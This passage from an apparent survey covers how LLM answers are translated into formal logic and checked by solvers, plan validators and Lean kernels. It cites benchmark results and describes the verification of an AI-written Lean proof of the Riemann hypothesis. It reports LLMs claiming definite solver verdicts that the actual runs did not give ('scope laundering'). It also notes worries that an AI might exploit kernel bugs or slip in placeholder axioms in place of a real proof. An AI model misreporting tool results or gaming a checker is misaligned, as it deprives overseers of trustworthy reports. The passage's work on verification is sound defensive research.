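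One of CogRec's prompts has a similar weakness. To settle the tie between *Dune* and *The Godfather*, it asks whether the user cares more about "visual spectacle" or "complex narrative". The user may care about neither and just like science fiction, but the prompt encourages the LLM to pick one of the two. CogRec can then turn the LLM's explanation into a permanent rule and use it as knowledge in later recommendations. Hu and colleagues didn't test how much the prompt's wording matters.

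Leaving out a fact can do as much harm. In the tidy-kitchen task, the user wanted mugs from the table to go into the dishwasher or the sink because they were dirty. The robot couldn't tell a clean mug from a dirty one, and the prompt didn't mention dirt. A reply that sent a dirty mug to the cupboard would therefore pass every test, since the robot could understand it, see the objects and carry it out. Success rose from 77.5% to 92.5% when Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty and gave it two similar facts about the kitchen.

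If the prompt omits the peanut allergy but the top level still has it on record, the top level can reject a suggestion of chicken satay, and only a prompt is wasted. If the top level has lost the fact too, it can't catch the mistake. Clarion's working memory has few slots and loses their contents quickly, so a fact that went into the prompt may be gone by the time the answer comes back. It is safer to store in long-term memory any fact that a rule depends on, and to retrieve it again for the check.

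Sun also allows the top level to consider less information than the LLM does. The LLM might suggest satay made with sunflower-seed butter because its prompt includes a past episode in which the guests enjoyed it. If the top level considers only its standard recipe for satay, it will reject a safe dish.

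## Translating an answer into a form that can be checked

An LLM's answer is a sentence, such as "Start with chicken satay". Before the top level can apply the peanut rule, the system has to translate that sentence into a statement that uses the same terms as the assistant's records, such as *serves(dinner, chicken_satay)*. Researchers call this step autoformalization.

The two levels in Sun's 2025 design exchange ordinary language, so almost every check depends on a translation. Sun doesn't give a procedure for translating, which leaves that to whoever chooses the inference engine.

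A translator also needs an agreed vocabulary. In their October 2026 survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues point out that nothing in a formula determines what its symbols mean. A solver treats *Cube(A)* exactly as it would *P(A)*. The choice of symbols also limits what a formula can express. One translation of "every student passed some exam" treats passing as a relation between a student and an exam. Another gives each student the single property "passed some exam", which doesn't record which exam it was. Both translations are acceptable, but a rule written in one vocabulary won't apply to a fact written in the other.

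### Running and being right

If the LLM leaves out a bracket when it translates an answer, the solver reports an error. A translation can also run without an error but have the wrong meaning. Suppose the assistant should reject a dish if a guest is allergic to at least one ingredient, but the translation rejects it only if a guest is allergic to every ingredient. The program then accepts chicken satay with peanut sauce for a guest with a peanut allergy, because the guest isn't allergic to the chicken.

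Two measures keep these failures apart. For *N* questions, let *e*<sub>*j*</sub> be 1 if the translation of question *j* runs and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*<sub>*j*</sub> be 1 if the answer it leads to is right. Then

execution rate = Σ *e*<sub>*j*</sub> / *N*

accuracy among executable translations = Σ *e*<sub>*j*</sub>*c*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ *e*<sub>*j*</sub>

If a system gives no answer when its translation fails to run, the product of the two is the share of all questions it gets right. Here are two invented systems, each with 100 questions:

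| | Translations that run | Right answers | Execution rate | Accuracy among executable translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 49 | 98% | 50% |
| System B | 70 | 63 | 70% | 90% |

System A gives 49 wrong answers without warning, while System B gives 7 and reports failure on 30. Reporting only the execution rate would hide this difference and make System A look better.

Real systems can closely resemble System A. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o translate 230 logic questions from a law school admission test into programs for a solver. When a program crashed, they gave the LLM the error message and let it try again, up to twice. These repairs raised the share of programs that ran from 87.8% to 97.4%, but only 46.9% of the programs that ran gave the right answer. In another trial with up to three repairs, one more program ran but accuracy was only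 37.3%, so accuracy evidently varies a good deal by chance.

Accuracy measures the faithfulness of a translation only indirectly. The test questions have five options, so a meaningless translation that yields one of them will be right about one time in five.

### An assumption the contract doesn't contain

Contracts are harder to translate than exam questions because they leave much unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested five LLMs on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Each clause came with a claim, and the system had to decide whether the claim followed from the clause, contradicted it, or did neither ("neutral").

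In one example, the clause requires either party to return all materials on request within a certain number of days, with the number left blank. The claim is that the recipient may keep some confidential information even after the return. Read strictly, the clause doesn't seem to settle this, because it applies only on request and covers materials without mentioning, for example, what the recipient's employees remember.

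The LLM's translation added several assumptions that aren't in the clause, including permissions, further duties to return things, and survival clauses, which keep certain obligations in force after the return. The prompt had asked the LLM to write down the assumptions that contracts usually rely on, so it could add some things, but not these.

Wang and colleagues describe the additions only in words. Some invented formulas show how much they can matter:

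- Clause: ∀*x* (Material(*x*) ∧ Requested(*x*) → MustReturn(*x*))
- Claim: ∃*x* (Confidential(*x*) ∧ MayKeep(*x*))

The clause says that the recipient must return every requested item of material, and the claim says that there is something confidential the recipient may keep. Nothing connects *MustReturn* with *MayKeep*, so a solver will classify the claim as neutral. Now suppose the translator adds a survival clause and a permission:

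- ∃*x* (Confidential(*x*) ∧ StaysSecret(*x*))
- ∀*x* (StaysSecret(*x*) → MayKeep(*x*))

The claim now follows. If the translator instead adds that all confidential information consists of requested materials, and that nobody may keep what they must return, the clause contradicts the claim. The solver's inferences are valid each time, and the verdict depends entirely on which assumptions the translator added.

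Lawyers rely on unstated assumptions too, so banning them all would not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the existing data according to strict logic, 71 claims changed from "follows" to "neutral". Even with written guidelines, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

The team compared three ways of classifying the claims. The LLM judged the text directly, or it translated the text and then reasoned over the formulas itself, or a solver worked on the formulas. The accuracies, in percent, were:

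| Model | LLM on the text | LLM on the formulas | Solver on the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 |

For all five models, the LLM judged the formulas more accurately than the solver did, but it beat direct judgement for only three. Wang and colleagues call this a trade-off between accuracy and logical faithfulness, because the LLM scores higher but its verdicts often don't follow from the formulas. They also asked each LLM to classify the claims by running the solver. In 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, the LLM reported a definite verdict when the actual run gave "neutral" or, in many of Qwen's cases, failed. They call this "scope laundering". A top level can avoid it by running the solver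 itself.

The LLMs are more accurate than the solver partly because some programs never worked. For DeepSeek, these made up 23.6% of the total, and each counts as an error for the solver, whereas an LLM can still give an answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the LLMs' use of unstated assumptions, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the labels are strict and an unwarranted assumption should usually lower accuracy.

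For a checker, false acceptance matters more than overall accuracy, and here the solver looks better. With DeepSeek, direct judgement declared that a neutral claim follows in 12.1% of all cases, compared with 2.9% for the LLM on the formulas and 1.1% for the solver. (With GPT-OSS, the solver did slightly worse than the LLM on the formulas, at 8.2% against 7.4%.)

### Discarding translations that can't be right

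Ni and colleagues' remedy is to make many translations and throw out those that give impossible results. For each question, their Draft-and-Prune method does the following 20 times:

1. An LLM drafts a plan in plain language. It lists the people and objects in the question, the variables that will represent them, and how each condition will become a constraint.
2. The LLM writes a program that follows the plan, and repairs it up to twice if it crashes.
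3. The solver runs the program and returns the set of options that the program counts as correct.
4. The method discards the program unless that set contains exactly one option.

The method then takes a vote among the remaining programs. If five programs return {B}, {B}, {A, B, D}, the empty set and {C}, the method discards the third and fourth, and B wins by two votes to one.

The method randomly varies the plans rather than the programs because sampling programs at random causes more crashes. With GPT-4, it answered 78.4% of the law school questions correctly, compared with 45.1% without the discarding step. Going from 10 to 20 programs added less than a percentage point, so extra votes alone don't help much. Most of the gain comes from using the fact that an exam question has exactly one right answer.

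That knowledge is often missing outside exams. If the kitchen assistant asks which of five menus are safe for the guests, the right answer might be three of them or none. Another plausibility test might work, such as rejecting any translation that makes even plain rice unsafe, but someone would have to devise it.

A wrong translation can also pass the test if it selects exactly one option and that option is wrong. In a breakdown of 51 questions that GPT-4 still got wrong, the method had discarded every program for only 19. It returned a wrong answer for the other 32, and in half of those cases a correct program had passed the test but was outvoted.

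Stronger models gain less from Draft-and-Prune. It raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, from 83.0% to 93.8%. Kimi-K2.5, a 2026 model, scored 95.7% by reasoning step by step in ordinary language and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune.

### Translating back again

Translators of ordinary languages sometimes test a translation by having someone translate it back. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, do this with logic, where a solver can compare the two versions exactly:

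1. An LLM translates a rule *x* into a formula *y*.
2. The LLM, without seeing *x*, translates *y* back into English.
3. The LLM, seeing only that English text, translates it into a new formula *y*′.
4. The solver looks for a situation in which *y* and *y*′ disagree. If none exists, they are equivalent, and the rule passes.
5. Otherwise an LLM decides which translation went wrong first. The system repairs that one, redoes the later ones, and tries again, up to three times.

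The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. With Claude Opus 4.6, repairs raised the share of traffic rules that passed from 44.7% to 85.3%. With GPT-5.2, they raised it from 61.3% to 82.7%, slightly less than the 84.7% achieved by redoing everything. GPT-5.2 located the fault in the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses, mostly because of the prompt's instruction to examine that translation first. When Claude made the diagnoses for GPT-5.2, the share of traffic rules that passed rose to 90.7%.

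A rule can pass the test even if its first formula was unfaithful. Suppose the host says "no peanuts, and no shellfish when Maria comes", and the first translation drops the second half. The English version will then be "no peanuts", the new formula will match the first, and the rule will pass. If steps 2 and 3 work perfectly, every rule passes, however bad its first translation was. The test is informative only to the extent that rules that are hard to translate cause errors at several steps.

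The evidence suggests that formulas that pass the round trip are often faithful, though passing is a weak signal. A separate language model compared the original rules with the English back-translations and classified the two as contradictory or unrelated for about 16% of the rules that passed and 29% of those that failed. In a small blind test, one of the researchers judged 13 of 14 passing formulas to be faithful, but also 8 of 11 failing ones. A failed round trip is therefore a reason to recheck a rule rather than proof that its formula is wrong.

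### Several translators and an approved vocabulary

Amazon Web Services sells a checker called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which companies use to test a chatbot's answers against their written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) first described it, and a later version of the paper (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives newer results.

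ARc translates the policy and the answer separately. LLMs first turn the policy into variables and rules. Each variable has a type and a description in plain English, such as "whether the admission day is in the low season". People can then read the rules in structured English, test them on examples and correct them. They need to do this only once per policy, before the chatbot goes into use.

When the chatbot answers a question, three LLMs independently translate the exchange into that fixed vocabulary. In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The translation has a premise *P* (the visitor is a senior, it is low season, and the visitor has $35.40) and a conclusion *C* (the visitor can't enter). ARc then measures how far the three translations agree:

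confidence = (number of translations that imply "if *P* then *C*" and allow *P* to be true) / 3

Without the second condition, a translation that made *P* impossible would support every conclusion, because an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is impossible. By default, ARc requires all three translations to agree and reports the answer as ambiguous if they don't. The translations agreed in the park example, and the solver found that the chatbot's answer doesn't follow, because a visitor who buys discounted credits can get in for $35.34. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 had both judged the answer to be correct.

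An and colleagues tested ARc three times on each of 563 question-answer pairs, using uncorrected policy translations. The answer being checked was correct in 1,131 of these tests and incorrect or incomplete in 558.

| Translations that must agree | Correct answers accepted | Other answers accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one made | 317 (28.0%) | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three | 191 (16.9%) | 14 | 6.8% |
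| Three of three | 169 (14.9%) | 10 | 5.6% |

The paper reports this as a "soundness" of 99.4%, but it defines soundness as the share of all decisions that aren't false acceptances. ARc isn't sound in the strict sense, since about one in 18 of the answers it accepted was wrong. Requiring agreement cut false acceptances from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved the number of correct answers ARc accepted.

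Comparing translations of an answer can't reveal a mistake in the translation of the policy, because all three rely on the same one, so people have to find such mistakes. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, the LLMs had translated "if your flight operated and you didn't travel, no refund" as a rule without exceptions. This contradicted another part of the policy, which promises a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. People spent several hours correcting such mistakes and settling ambiguities. Before the corrections, ARc accepted 11 of the 44 correct answers and 2 of the 18 others. Afterwards, it accepted 20 of the correct answers and none of the others. The numbers are small, and only about a third of the tests were withheld from the people making the corrections.

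A fixed vocabulary also has gaps. If the kitchen assistant has a term for "contains peanuts" but none for "may contain traces of peanuts", the translator must choose a poor substitute or give up. Missing terms were the main obstacle to translating driving law in *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that compares the formulas from several LLMs for differences in meaning. They were also one reason some of Amrollahi and colleagues' rules never passed.

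When LLM translations of a rule disagree, choosing the most common one isn't always safe. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "all requests to the payment service must be authenticated". Different translations might require a security certificate plus a signed token, the certificate alone, or any valid credentials. If the most common translation is too lenient, the system will let through requests that it should block.

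The method uses a solver to order the candidates from strictest to most lenient. It starts with the strictest candidates that meet the requirement and asks an LLM whether the extra cases allowed by the next candidate still satisfy the original sentence. If the LLM answers yes, the method moves to the more lenient candidate; otherwise it stops. The rule can become unsafe only if the LLM wrongly answers yes, since stopping too early just leaves the rule inconveniently strict.

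Experts judged the results for 20 security requirements at Amazon. The method never chose an unsafe formula, while majority voting chose one in 25% of cases. Asking the same LLM about each whole formula also led to an unsafe choice in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the LLM rejected every candidate. However, Acar and Goldweber confirmed that the method made three unsafe choices among 152 further requirements, and they checked only the cases that another LLM had flagged.

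### Translators that correct mistakes

A translator that prepares an LLM's answer for a checker must preserve the answer's errors. If the LLM suggests peanut sauce and the translator writes "sunflower-seed sauce" because that makes more sense for these guests, the checker will approve a dish the LLM never proposed, and the host will serve the peanut sauce.

Most tests use only correct statements and so can't detect this. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, took correct steps from mathematical arguments and altered them so that they were almost always wrong. A translator turned both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each result. They distinguish three kinds of unfaithful translation:

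- **Error induction:** a correct step becomes a false statement.
- **Silent correction:** an incorrect step becomes a true statement.
- **Semantic drift:** the translation is as true or false as the original but means something different.

The prover can detect error induction and silent correction, but not semantic drift, and it sometimes finds neither a proof nor a refutation. The score can therefore show that a translator is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

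In one case, a translator called Kimina received an altered step whose condition required 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5. Kimina declared *x* to be a natural number, although it had correctly used a real number for the original step. No natural number satisfies the condition, so the false conclusion became provable. ARc closes the same loophole by requiring that *P* can be true.

Cornish and colleagues tested eight translators on 12,784 steps and their altered versions. All four models trained specially for translation into Lean often corrected mistakes silently, and the ones that were best at translating correct steps made these corrections most often. The other four, general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them much less often. A specialist translator that does very well on correct mathematics may therefore be the worse choice for checking an LLM's reasoning.

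Brunello and colleagues conclude in their survey that the strongest reasoning models translate well when someone supplies the vocabulary and its meanings. They find it hard to say which additional techniques work best, partly because the standard test sets contain wrong reference translations. They also write that "semantic verification is an open challenge". A solver can only compare formulas with each other, so a person or an LLM has to judge whether a formula matches an English sentence. People can do this for a refund policy that changes once a year, but not for every answer a chatbot gives, so most of these methods still rely on an LLM to make that judgement.

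## Checking an answer against explicit knowledge

Once the LLM's answer is in a formal language, a program can compare it with the top level's rules and facts. The right program depends on whether the answer is a single decision, a claim about a policy, a sequence of actions or a proof.

### Four kinds of checker

| Checker | What goes in | What it computes | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule matcher | Stored rules, and facts that include the LLM's answer | Which rules have all their conditions met | Those rules' conclusions, such as "reject this dish" |
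| Solver | Rules, facts and a claim, all as formulas | Whether they can all hold at once | "Satisfiable", "unsatisfiable" or "unknown" |
| Plan validator | A starting situation, a goal, a description of each possible action, and a plan | The situation after each action | "Valid", or the point where the plan fails |
| Proof assistant's kernel | A formal statement and a complete proof | Whether each step obeys the rules of the logic | "Accepted" or an error |

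Rule matching is the simplest method. The kitchen assistant adds *serves(dinner, chicken_satay)* to its facts and finds peanuts in the ingredient list, so the peanut rule applies. Rule matchers usually treat any fact missing from their records as false, so if the recipe file lists the chicken and lime but leaves out the peanut sauce, the rule doesn't apply and the assistant accepts the dish.

A solver makes no such assumption. Given the same incomplete recipe, it finds that the dish may or may not contain peanuts. It rules out peanuts only if someone adds a formula to state that the ingredient list is complete.

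A plan validator needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes. Suppose an LLM generates a plan for a one-armed robot to pick up a mug, open the cupboard, put the mug inside and close the cupboard. The validator starts with the mug in the dish rack, the robot's hand empty and the cupboard closed. After the first action, the hand is full. Opening the cupboard requires an empty hand, so the validator stops and reports the second step as an error. If the robot opens the cupboard first, all four actions work and the final situation matches the goal. If the description of opening the cupboard had left out the empty hand requirement, the validator would have accepted the first plan too.

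A proof assistant's kernel only checks the proof it is given, so a statement may still be true even if the kernel rejects a proof of it. Similarly, a failed plan doesn't show that the robot can't put the mug away.

### Follows, contradicted or undetermined

A solver can classify a claim *C* against a body of knowledge *K* in two runs:

1. Can *K* and the denial of *C* hold together? If not, *C* follows from *K*.
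2. Can *K* and *C* hold together? If not, *K* contradicts *C*.

If both combinations are possible, *K* leaves *C* undetermined. If neither is, *K* is contradictory and the solver would "prove" any claim, so it is worth testing *K* alone first. *VERUS-LM* (2025), a system that translates problem descriptions into logic, includes this test. If the rules contradict each other, the system treats this as a mistranslation by the LLM and requests a correction.

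Suppose a shop refunds unopened goods within 30 days of purchase, or defective goods at any time. A customer returns a pair of headphones after 20 days. The customer has opened them and they work perfectly, but the LLM grants a refund. Let *E* stand for the shop's condition:

*E* = (Unopened ∧ Days ≤ 30) ∨ Defective

For these headphones *E* is false, because they are neither unopened nor defective. A translator could encode the policy in two ways:

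- "If": *E* → Refund
- "Only if": Refund → *E*

Under the first encoding, the rule's "if" part is false, so the rule holds whether or not the shop pays. Both runs of the solver find a possible situation, so the verdict is "undetermined". Under the second encoding, a refund requires *E* to be true, but the facts make it false. The second run finds no possible situation, so the verdict is "contradicted".

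"Only if" has a gap of its own, since it never establishes that a customer is owed a refund. A shop that wants its checker to recognize both good and bad refunds needs "if and only if":

| Headphones returned after 20 days | "If" | "Only if" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened, working | Undetermined | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Unopened, working | Follows | Undetermined | Follows |
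| Opened, may or may not work | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Such a policy is usually worded "we refund unopened goods within 30 days", which literally states an "if" condition. Customers and staff also read it as "only if", so a translator has to decide whether to encode that reading too. No encoding helps in the last row, because a fact is missing and somebody has to test the headphones to establish it.

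The top level also needs a policy for undetermined answers. It could accept any answer the rules don't contradict, but with the "if" encoding it would then accept every refund, because a rule that only specifies when to pay can never contradict a payment. It could instead accept only answers that follow from the rules, which is safer but rejects many good answers when the rules are incomplete.

### Why checking is often cheaper

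Checking an answer can take far less computation than finding one, which is a good reason to let an LLM guess and a program check. Suppose a banquet has ten courses, with five candidate dishes for each and a list of pairs of dishes that don't go together. There are 5¹⁰ possible menus, or almost ten million, but checking one menu means looking at only 45 pairs. An eleventh course would multiply the number of menus by five and add just ten pairs to the check. Solvers skip most of the bad menus, but in hard cases their search time still grows steeply with the number of courses. Similarly, validating a plan of 20 actions takes 20 simulated steps, while a planner with ten possible actions at each step faces 10²⁰ sequences.

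The advantage disappears when the answer is that something doesn't exist. If the LLM's answer is that no menu satisfies the rules, the checker has no menu to inspect and must somehow rule out all ten million. Checking that an answer is the best one also takes a lot of computation. A validator can confirm that a plan works, but not that no shorter plan would.

"*C* follows from *K*" is another claim of this kind, because it means that no situation makes *K* true and *C* false. A solver can settle this almost instantly for the refund example. If the rules make general statements about unlimited numbers of things, no program can settle every case, so the solver sometimes runs out of time and returns "unknown".

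A written proof turns such a search back into a routine check, but someone must write it in full detail. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. It is 13 million lines long, and at that size even a routine check needs a powerful computer. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes running out of memory while trying to compile it. Buzzard succeeded after borrowing a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic.

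### Checking an LLM's reasoning step by step

An LLM can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and a check of the answer alone will miss that. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check each step of the written reasoning:

1. An LLM translates the step into a formula, adding new terms to the vocabulary if necessary.
2. A solver called Z3 tests whether the formula follows from the statements established so far or contradicts them.
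3. If the step is undetermined, an LLM suggests premises that would support it, taken from the question, a source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any premise that contradicts the established statements, and the solver tests the step again.
4. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT labels it "ungrounded".

The reasoning passes only if every step follows. VeriCoT lists the premises it had to add, and another LLM can judge whether they are acceptable.

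In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with a parent, Bob, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The LLM's reasoning says that Charlie is at most 18. Nothing so far connects birth years with ages, so VeriCoT adds a common-sense premise:

∀*x*, *y*: age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step now follows. The source document says that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, so the conclusion follows too.

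Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have found a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15". That is wrong for the premise as printed, which sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age. A ten-year-old Charlie would satisfy both statements, so the solver would find the step undetermined, as it did with the "if" version of the refund policy. To get a contradiction, VeriCoT would also need a lower limit, such as a premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

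The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on logic puzzles (ProofWriter) and on questions about biomedical research (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The last column below can be calculated from the other three. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Reasoning that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall | Right answers among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
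| Logic puzzles | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 61 |
| Biomedical research | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80 |
| Tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 79 |

Feng and colleagues call the check a strong predictor of whether the final answer is right. That is fair for the logic puzzles, but on the biomedical questions, the answers that failed were right almost as often as those that passed. A top level that rejected every failure there would discard three quarters of the answers, four out of five of them correct. Failure mostly means that VeriCoT couldn't reconstruct the argument. These figures cover only final answers, so they don't show how often VeriCoT judged the reasoning correctly.

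Almost every pass depends on premises that an LLM supplied. With the stage that supplies them switched off, the pass rate was between 0.6% and 3.3%. The solver guarantees only that the formulas follow from the premises. The LLM judge found 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable, depending on the test, so a fair number are doubtful.

*VeryTrace* (2026) treats reasoning more like a plan. It turns the text into a series of explicit state changes, applies fixed checks to them, and has an LLM audit the rest. It did better than prompting methods on competition mathematics, planning tasks and puzzles about family relationships.

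Other researchers make the solver part of the reasoning. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains LLMs to write programs for Z3, read its output and repair the programs before answering. It evaluates the quality of the programs as well as the answers.

### Placeholders and added axioms in Lean

Mathematics is the best case for a checker because a proof should follow entirely from definitions and a few axioms, without premises from common sense. Even so, a proof that Lean accepts can establish less than it seems to.

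People writing Lean proofs often start with an outline and fill in the details later. They mark each gap with the word *sorry*, which Lean accepts in place of a proof. Lean shows a warning at the gap, but according to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one still gets the check marks that indicate a complete proof.

Authors can also add axioms. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line by citing that axiom. The kernel would accept the proof because it follows from the axioms in the file.

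A single Lean command exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes any *sorry*, because Lean records it as an axiom. An ordinary proof should depend on at most three standard axioms. The first makes equivalent statements equal, the second is the axiom of choice, and the third lets related objects count as the same, as 1 o'clock and 13 o'clock do on a clock face.

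Lean files can also run code while they compile, and that code could add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. A tool called lean4checker guards against this by rechecking the compiled proofs with the kernel. Code from a determined attacker could still tamper with the compiled files or the computer. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, whatever the AI's intentions, and recommends a stricter tool, Comparator, for them.

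To use Comparator, a trusted person writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem with *sorry* as its proof. The "solution" file states the same theorem and proves it. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It compiles each file in a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) and exports the result as plain data.
2. It confirms that the two theorems are the same, including every definition they rely on.
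3. It confirms that the solution uses only permitted axioms.
4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, optionally, through other checkers.

The second step catches a solution that changes the meaning of a term, such as by redefining "prime" as "even". It can't fix a badly designed challenge. In an example from the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, the challenger wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The challenge is to define a statement *S* and prove that the hypothesis holds if and only if *S* does. The challenger expects *S* to be simply "true" or "false", but a solution can define *S* as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. Comparator will accept this solution, so a person or another program also needs to check the definition in a challenge of this kind.

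### The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too much for anyone to read.

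A day later, people who develop and use Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that Buzzard had set out in a blog post the week before: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the one in Mathlib.

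Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran four checks on the university's computers, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the results:

| Check | Fault it could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all the files | Missing or broken code | No errors |
| List the axioms | Placeholders and added axioms | Only the three standard axioms |
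| Run every file through Lean's kernel again | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | All 175,187 accepted |
| Run the proof through nanoda, a separately written kernel | A bug in Lean's own kernel | 1,484,729 definitions and theorems checked, no errors |

The last check matters because kernels are programs and have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how people using AI found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers in 2026. Some users began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hadn't seen any AI agent try this unless someone had asked it to. A false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel will probably fail in another, because two teams seldom make the same mistake.

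To reduce the remaining doubt, Breitner had built con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. That proof and a similar one for a checker called con-ron assume only that standard set theory is sound, so they also address the worry that Lean's logic, and not just its code, might let someone prove a falsehood. Both checkers accepted Alpöge's proof.

Not every checker accepted the proof at the first attempt. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean as having "declined", because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them when Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, raised the limit. These failures came from limits in the checkers and were not evidence against the proof.

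The checks took little time compared with the search for a proof. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through Comparator with six kernels, and all six had accepted it after five hours.

Mathematicians now know the theorem is true but are still working out why. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of several AI systems, was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

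### Why people still have to read the statement

All these checks show that a certain formula is a theorem. Only a reader can confirm that the formula is the Riemann hypothesis. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is:

∀*s*: ζ(*s*) = 0 ∧ *s* ∉ {−2, −4, −6, …} ∧ *s* ≠ 1 → Re(*s*) = 1/2

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is one half. Zeta is zero at the negative even numbers, so if the statement didn't exclude them, −2 would be a counterexample.

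*The Twenty Lines*, an Artificial Wasteland web page that goes through the statement clause by clause, recounts the odder history of the exception for 1. Mathematically, zeta has no value at 1. But every function in Lean has a value everywhere, partly because Lean defines 1/0 as 0, and Mathlib's zeta function is about −0.977 at 1. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it made no exception for 1, and two other mathematicians pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference.

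Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof appeared. Experts had plenty of time to examine it, and nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

A valid proof is some evidence that the formal statement is right, because it rules out statements that are accidentally false. The Xena post gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for "natural numbers" may forget that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the formal statement is false and has no valid proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous. If a version of the Riemann hypothesis applied only to numbers that were both greater than 2 and less than 1, every kernel would accept a very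 short proof of it.

Mathlib's line is short because the library already defines zeta, but checking the statements of other theorems takes far more reading. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Lean code that accompanies a paper also doesn't always match the paper's main result. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't said that it did.

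Alpöge's files also prove a generalized form of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to zeta. The formal statements of this generalized form come from the release itself, not from Mathlib, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the original hypothesis. Rubinstein's verification page explains why the other statements are also correct. Identical text can mean different things in different versions of Mathlib, because the meanings of its terms depend on the version. The shortened proof uses a different version from the original, and some of the underlying definitions differ. Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions match, but hasn't formally checked that the statements are equivalent.

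## Correcting and refining an answer with feedback from the checker

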